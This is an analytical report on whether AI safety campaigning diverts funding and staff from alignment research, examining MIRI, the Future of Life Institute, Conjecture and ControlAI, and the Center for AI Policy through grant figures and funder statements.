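Green-Lowe infers that grantmakers favour research because they understand it and often know the people who do it. He says that none of the five funders scores AI governance applications against a detailed published list of criteria, so nothing forces a grantmaker to notice such a preference. He had spent five years helping to run grant rounds for homelessness services, in which judges gave each application points for specific results and published the scores. He wants AI safety funders to do the same, and to hire many more people from politics and from other foundations.

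The inference is plausible, but the similar ratios of researchers to advocates among grantmakers and in the field don't establish it. A young field founded by researchers would have similar ratios even if every grantmaker were fair. A funder that had already decided to support research would also hire people who could judge it. A better test would be to compare how grantmakers from each background score the same applications.

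Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders before publishing. Several corrected factual errors and some defended their methods, but he says none answered his main point. One grantmaker worried that groups would chase any published target, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said no well-functioning fund has formal criteria, which Green-Lowe countered with examples from mainstream foundations. Another thought cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate reliably that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. One reviewer said public complaints like his could make it harder to recruit grantmakers with political experience.

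The refusals Green-Lowe published give other possible explanations. Open Philanthropy told him that it sets an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because their tax treatment makes funding for them scarce. It also doubted his group's political abilities. Longview said it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund, and an SFF recommender said much the same about American policy organisations.

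If these last two answers are accurate, his group lost to other policy groups. The money would have stayed in policy whether or not he got it, so the decision would not have affected funding for alignment research. However, funders are often tactful in rejection letters, and "policy organisation" may include think tanks that do the academic-style research he objects to.

Researchers have had similar trouble with funders. Apart Research, which does technical safety work, has complained that Open Philanthropy engaged with it only to a limited extent and that it missed the chance to answer the funder's doubts. Poor communication from funders therefore isn't good evidence of a bias against advocates.

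The shortage of grantmakers is one reason funders' spending can differ from their stated priorities. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, with only a tiny number of advisers to find projects for them. A foundation may want to fund more advocacy but still fund mostly research because its staff already know how to assess a laboratory. There are also fewer campaign groups than laboratories that can use the money well.

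Small donors face fewer of these obstacles, and some advocates appeal to those donors directly. *Stop donating to AI safety research* urges individuals to redirect their gifts from research charities to lobbying and advocacy groups, arguing that research has plenty of money and that legislation would give researchers more time. In reply to a commenter's questions, its author agreed that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than a group's tax status. Donors who follow the advice exactly take a dollar from research for each dollar they give to a campaign. Only a very large number of small donors could affect a field that now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

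### The complaint from the research side

Few researchers have argued at similar length that campaigns are taking money and people from their field. The best argument for that view is the shortage of supervisors that MATS's interviewees described, which money alone does not fix. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* had already reported on 31 interviews about the field's staffing in 2024, so employers' concern about talent is not new.

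A campaign can take a respected scientist's time away from research without hiring them, by asking them to brief legislators. Suppose a senior researcher spends ten hours a week supervising four juniors, with two and a half hours for each. If briefings take up five of those hours, two juniors lose their supervisor. The researcher is still counted as a full-time member of the laboratory, and no donor has moved any money.

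Short timelines make this worse. The median respondent at the Summit thought there was an even chance that AI could do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2033. Someone who enters the field in 2026 and needs five years to become a good supervisor would have only two years left to train others. A mentor lost now might therefore not be replaced in time, whereas a campaign can in principle recruit new supporters within months.

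Richard Ngo, who has written about how movements end up harming their own causes, argues that raising awareness without concrete proposals can feed the race to build AI, including the founding of new companies like OpenAI. Some talented people who first hear of AI's dangers through a campaign might then go and build it. In the earlier formula for people, this would lower m, the number of new researchers each campaigner brings in, and could make it negative.

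Senior researchers who want to help a campaign can limit the damage to alignment research by passing most of the briefings to someone else. Many legislators have never discussed these risks with anyone, and a well-informed junior colleague can probably handle the first conversation. The argument is also much weaker when a campaign hires people who were never going to supervise alignment research, which seems true of most known pause campaigners. The supervisors who are most worried about losing staff also have a personal interest, because they can fill their teams more easily when more juniors stay in research.

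## Organisations that moved between research and campaigning

An organisation's change of course is easier to trace than a researcher's resignation, because organisations publish accounts and have to explain themselves to donors. MIRI gave up most of its alignment research to campaign. FLI began by funding research and now also runs large campaigns of its own, while ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, a research company. The Center for AI Policy was an advocacy group from the start, but its closure in 2025 gives some indication of where a campaign's staff and money go when it ends.

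### MIRI

MIRI worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022. In January 2024 it announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the priority changed because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the new aim as convincing the major powers to shut down that development worldwide.

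MIRI's research was already shrinking before it turned to campaigning. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that its main research push of the previous few years had largely failed. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, it scaled back its alignment ambitions in 2021 and 2022 while it rethought its strategy. Between 2019 and 2023, its annual spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and was lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million. It projected $5.6 million for 2024, the first year of the new strategy. So the campaign mostly filled a gap that research had left. MIRI's leaders might have looked harder for a new research direction if campaigning had not seemed possible, but the order of events counts against the idea that campaigning displaced a healthy research programme.

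Much of the money for MIRI's shift towards campaigning came from people who had given before it happened. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, and it says large gifts in 2020 and 2021 made one unnecessary. A donor who gave $1 million in 2021 may have thought of it as research funding and then seen part of it pay for a communications team. Grant records don't show this kind of displacement, because no donor made a new decision.

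Some of those donors were probably content with the result. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member said that donations once led to alignment papers and more recently to governance work and a book. MIRI seeks donors who will let it change tactics without making it justify every step.

#### Where the researchers went

One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could switch to outreach. MIRI dealt with this largely by hiring new communications and governance teams. Its technical team, which McAleese put at ten people, closed in 2024.

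Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known and clearest examples of alignment researchers who became campaigners. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller and, according to MIRI (2025), was the centre of the 2025 campaign. But both had already lost confidence in research, so it is doubtful that they would have done much more of it.

Evan Hubinger had already left MIRI for Anthropic, where he kept working on alignment. Thomas Larsen, who did safety research at MIRI, later founded the Center for AI Policy. Sam Eisenstat continued his mathematical research, which SFF has funded separately from MIRI's general work.

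Eisenstat's grants are a useful test of whether other people paid for the work that MIRI dropped. The table adds the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and Dovetail, which also work in or close to agent foundations, MIRI's former speciality. The figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| SFF main-round grants, $ thousand | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
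|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's programme | 103 | 593 | 500 |
| AFFINE | 0 | 244 | 203 |
| CORAL | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Dovetail | 0 | 0 | 1,019 |
| Total | 103 | 977 | 1,722 |

At $200,000 a year each, MIRI's ten technical staff would have cost $6 million over these three years. SFF gave $2.8 million, a little under half of that, mostly in 2026. Eisenstat's share, about $1.2 million, would pay for one person for six years at that rate. These groups would probably have received some of the money even if MIRI had kept its team, so the amount that replaced the old team's funding is smaller. Other funders may have added to it.

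The small Corrigibility Research Fund also pays for work on corrigibility, the design of AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. MIRI helped to establish this subject. Manifund reports that more than 100 people applied to the fund's first round and eight received a total of $132,000. The fund has also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Not every applicant was a good researcher, but with more than twelve applicants for each grant, corrigibility research seems to be short of money as well as experienced people.

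MIRI's campaigners still have some say over research funding. Soares and Yudkowsky are among the fifteen confirmed evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

#### MIRI's new money

MIRI returned to fundraising in December 2025 with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

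| Source | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Returning small donors (155) | 1.1 | 7% |
| New small donors (195) | 0.7 | 4% |
| SFF match | 1.6 | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | 2.9 | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | 10.0 | 61% |

More than half of the small donors were new, as one would expect if the book and the campaign were reaching new people. But they gave about $3,500 each on average, compared with about $7,200 for returning donors, and Moskovitz alone gave more than 14 times as much as all of them together. At least one donor, Blake Borgeson, whom MIRI thanks by name, also funds technical work. He put $400,000 into SFF's 2024 round for hardware that could enforce limits on AI chips.

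Moskovitz's $10 million is about twenty times what he gave PauseAI Global through SFF. The two large gifts bring the likely 2026 income of the PauseAI groups, ControlAI and MIRI to about $19 million to $25 million, if ControlAI raises $4 million to $10 million. The undisclosed donations to Public First Action would then be two to three times that total, instead of five to ten times without the gifts. Part of MIRI's money will pay for governance research rather than pause advocacy.

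An estimated 10% to 40% of the PauseAI groups' funding would otherwise have gone to alignment research. If the same range applies to these two gifts, research lost between $1.3 million and $5.2 million. The low end seems more likely for Moskovitz's share, because most of his research funding goes through Coefficient Giving, which says it is limited more by staff time than by money. There is no similar basis for judging what the anonymous donor would otherwise have funded.

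MIRI says it has roughly tripled its reserves, which implies about $24 million, or around four years of spending at the 2024 rate. The reserves will probably run out sooner than that, because *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* set out plans to expand the team in 2026. The communications staff expected to produce less new material and spend more time helping others who are raising the alarm.

### The Future of Life Institute

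The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the most likely example of a funder moving from research to campaigning. Elon Musk's seed money paid for what FLI's *Finances* calls the first academic grant programme in AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, that 2015 programme provided $7 million for 37 projects. After Vitalik Buterin's large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, FLI announced another $25 million for research grants and fellowships over several years.

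#### Reading the accounts

Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* records $372.7 million in grants in 2022 and $9.9 million in 2023. Most of the 2022 figure was a transfer between related organisations, so the drop does not show a collapse in research funding. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* says that most of Buterin's gift became an endowment, and Cause IQ shows that the related Future of Life Foundation alone received $25 million in 2022. The Lightcone Foundation, FLI's main funder, is another related body.

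Later years are easier to compare. The 2024 column uses the rounded percentages that the Future of Life Institute published for total spending of $17 million.

| FLI's spending, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | 9.9 | 8.3 | 26.7 |
| Its own programmes | 5.4 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| Management | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Grants as a share of the total | 60% | 49% | 58% |

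FLI's spending on its own programmes, which include its campaigns, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, and its grants grew almost as fast. If FLI had divided its 2025 spending in the same proportions as in 2023, it would have given away $27.9 million, only $1.2 million more than it did. On these figures, FLI's campaigns have taken very little money from its grants.

#### What the grants pay for

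A bigger change may have taken place within the grants. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* describes eight of them. They support:

- a journalism project on the AI industry's threats to society
- CARMA, which does research on AI risk and promotes it
- a faith-based discussion of AI in Utah
- a Foresight Institute programme on hopeful visions of the future
- online videos and other content from the production company HITRECORD
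- a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project at an institute that studies marriage and family life
- the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI
- a fellowship for people starting policy careers in Europe

CARMA and the association may do some technical work, but none of the eight grants is plainly for alignment research, a striking difference from the 37 projects of 2015.

However, the list is incomplete. FLI says it shows "some of" the grants and that many others went through calls for proposals. The list also omits the gift to PauseAI Global. It gives no amounts, so in principle alignment research could have received anything from very little to most of the $26.7 million FLI gave away in 2025.

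Earlier grants suggest that the true figure is well short of the maximum. In a 2023 SFF round, FLI gave $1.5 million to four groups, all working on policy or forecasting. In 2024 it put $1 million into the SFF round on hardware, mostly for university research. This research is technical, but it is more useful for enforcing limits on AI than for making AI do what people intend. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Announces 16 Grants for Problem-Solving AI* (2024) included studies of AI in maternal healthcare in Kenya and other health projects. A count of "research grants" would include these, although they don't advance alignment.

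The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not reduce its support for young alignment researchers as soon as it began to campaign for a pause. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes an expanded Vitalik Buterin fellowship programme in the same year as the open letter that called for a six-month pause. The PhD fellowship covered five years of tuition and fees, with a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities. Granted AI lists a November 2025 deadline for the fellowship, which FLI has since paused.

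The pause in fellowships is the most direct sign of a retreat from alignment research. Its effects will take years to appear, because students who already have a fellowship can finish their degrees. In February 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million on a campaign that began in five American states. If tuition and fees cost another $40,000 a year, a fellowship costs $400,000, so $8 million would train 20 researchers. The campaign is for AI regulation, so it counts as policy advocacy but not as pause advocacy. There is no evidence that FLI paused the fellowships to pay for it.

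#### What donors and staff have said

Buterin has publicly distanced himself from FLI. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, he said the group had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. He had expected it to raise at most $10 million to $25 million from the tokens he gave in 2021, but it raised about $500 million.

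This supports the claim that FLI changed, but it is weaker evidence about alignment research. FLI's earlier agenda covered other dangers, such as nuclear war, and work on those may have lost as much as alignment did. Buterin also objected to the content of FLI's policies, calling safeguards built into AI models and biosynthesis tools too fragile. If the tokens had raised only what he expected, FLI could hardly have afforded both a $25 million research programme and its present campaigns.

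FLI's staff see a political opening. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The newspaper also reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, had found that the public worries less about existential risk than about jobs or human relationships. That may be why FLI funds groups concerned with faith and family life. People who would not give to an alignment laboratory might still support AI regulation for their children's sake.

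FLI's move into campaigning has probably drawn very few people from alignment research, because FLI mostly paid academics at other institutions and did not run a large laboratory. The Seismic Foundation's staff came from marketing. Any loss to research is mainly of money and may come later. The Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025. Even if the whole $372.7 million from 2022 had gone into that foundation, it would last about eight years at that rate without investment gains. Campaign spending now could therefore reduce what is left for research in the 2030s.

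### Conjecture and ControlAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company Conjecture in London in 2022 to do alignment research. It published work on interpretability and later turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow and check. Andrea Miotti worked on policy there before founding ControlAI, and Alfour is one of his co-authors on ControlAI's plan for spending $50 million a year.

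It would be misleading to describe ControlAI as a laboratory that became a campaign, despite its shared origins with Conjecture. Miotti already worked on policy, so alignment research did not lose a researcher when he left. Conjecture also raised money from investors, who want a return that a campaign for a ban cannot offer, so very little of that money would have been available to ControlAI. ControlAI's donors would not necessarily have invested in Conjecture either.

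Some of the interpretability work continued elsewhere. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on it at Conjecture, helped to found Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. SFF recommended $643,000 for Apollo in the second half of 2023. Sharkey had moved from one research organisation to another, but anyone looking only at Conjecture's staff page could easily have counted his departure as a loss to research.

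The clearest loss to research was probably the founders' time, which headcounts don't measure. Leahy became a well-known public advocate of stopping the race to superintelligence while still running Conjecture.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for about two years. Its main proposal was a licensing system for the most capable AI, with independent audits, changes to liability law and emergency powers for the government. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. The group did not campaign for a pause, but it had the same difficulty finding funders as some groups that do.

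It had ten staff near the end. At $150,000 each, the figure assumed earlier for ControlAI, they would have cost $1.5 million a year. SFF's $288,000 grant in 2024 would have covered about ten weeks of that cost.

Green-Lowe blames the group's closure largely on funders who understand research better than politics, but Open Philanthropy doubted the group's political abilities. The first post of *An Activist View of AI Governance* was partly an appeal for donations to the group.

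A former employee later gave some support to both sides, saying that the group had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders said that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the employee came to give these failings more weight. The employee's account is more believable than a complaint from either side would be because it is an admission against interest.

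The employee still thought that funders set the bar for advocates too high. Some worry that a weak group uses up the little time that legislators have for AI, or that clumsy lobbying makes AI safety a partisan issue. The first worry assumes that legislators' interest is fixed. A congressman who came to one of the group's demonstrations later attended other AI safety events, which suggests that interest can grow, though one example does not settle the matter. People disagree in the same way about whether the supply of donors' money is fixed.

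The second worry, that a bad campaign can hurt other groups' chances of getting a hearing, is harder to answer. A failed experiment usually wastes only its own budget. The former employee accepted that this difference justified a higher standard for campaigners than for researchers, but thought funders were setting it too high. AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and careful advocates might make it less partisan.

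#### What happened after it closed

If campaigns take many people from alignment research, some of those people should return to it when a campaign fails. Green-Lowe expected most of his ten staff to leave the AI safety field altogether, which suggests that few of them would have been alignment researchers if the group had never existed. But this was only a prediction, and two years of lobbying may have made it harder for them to return to technical work. Larsen, the founder who had been a researcher at MIRI, went on to forecasting work at the AI Futures Project. Lobbying may well have drawn him away from alignment research, and he did not return to it when he stopped lobbying.

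The money does not seem to have returned to research either. The Center for AI Policy received nothing in SFF's 2025 main round, while grants to the AI Policy Institute, Encode and the Secure AI Project rose from a combined $192,000 in 2024 to $2.5 million in 2025. The grant to another lobbying group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, fell by $849,000. Still, the recommenders had other advocates to choose from, so the $288,000 more likely went to one of them than to a laboratory.

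### How typical are these cases?

MIRI is the only one of these organisations where alignment research clearly shrank while campaigning grew, and its research began to shrink first. FLI's grants have grown, though fewer of them seem to be for alignment. Judging by Conjecture and the Center for AI Policy, campaigning organisations often seem to recruit from policy work, even when they share founders with research groups. Larsen, Soares and Yudkowsky are exceptions, which fits the earlier finding that the seniority of the people who move matters as much as their number.

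These four organisations are well known because something dramatic happened to them, so they provide almost no evidence of how often such changes happen. A laboratory whose leaders considered campaigning and decided to stay in research would have no reason to announce it. McAleese's technical list has 70 organisations, including three that had closed by 2025. MIRI is the only one (1.4% of the list) known to have replaced most of its research with campaigning, and its ten technical staff equal less than 2% of the field. Smaller changes, such as a laboratory giving two of its twenty researchers a policy role, could easily have gone unnoticed.

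A case history also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. If MIRI had rejected campaigning in 2024, it might have rebuilt its research team, in which case the field lost a laboratory to the campaign. But MIRI might instead have closed and returned its remaining money to donors. In that case the field lost nothing, and the decision to campaign may even have kept together an organisation that still hosts Eisenstat's work.

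Donors who care whether their money funds research or campaigning can restrict their gifts. SFF restricted its money for Eisenstat to his programme, so MIRI could not spend it on a book tour. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute held no donor-restricted money at the end of 2025, so its board could spend everything it had on either research or campaigns.
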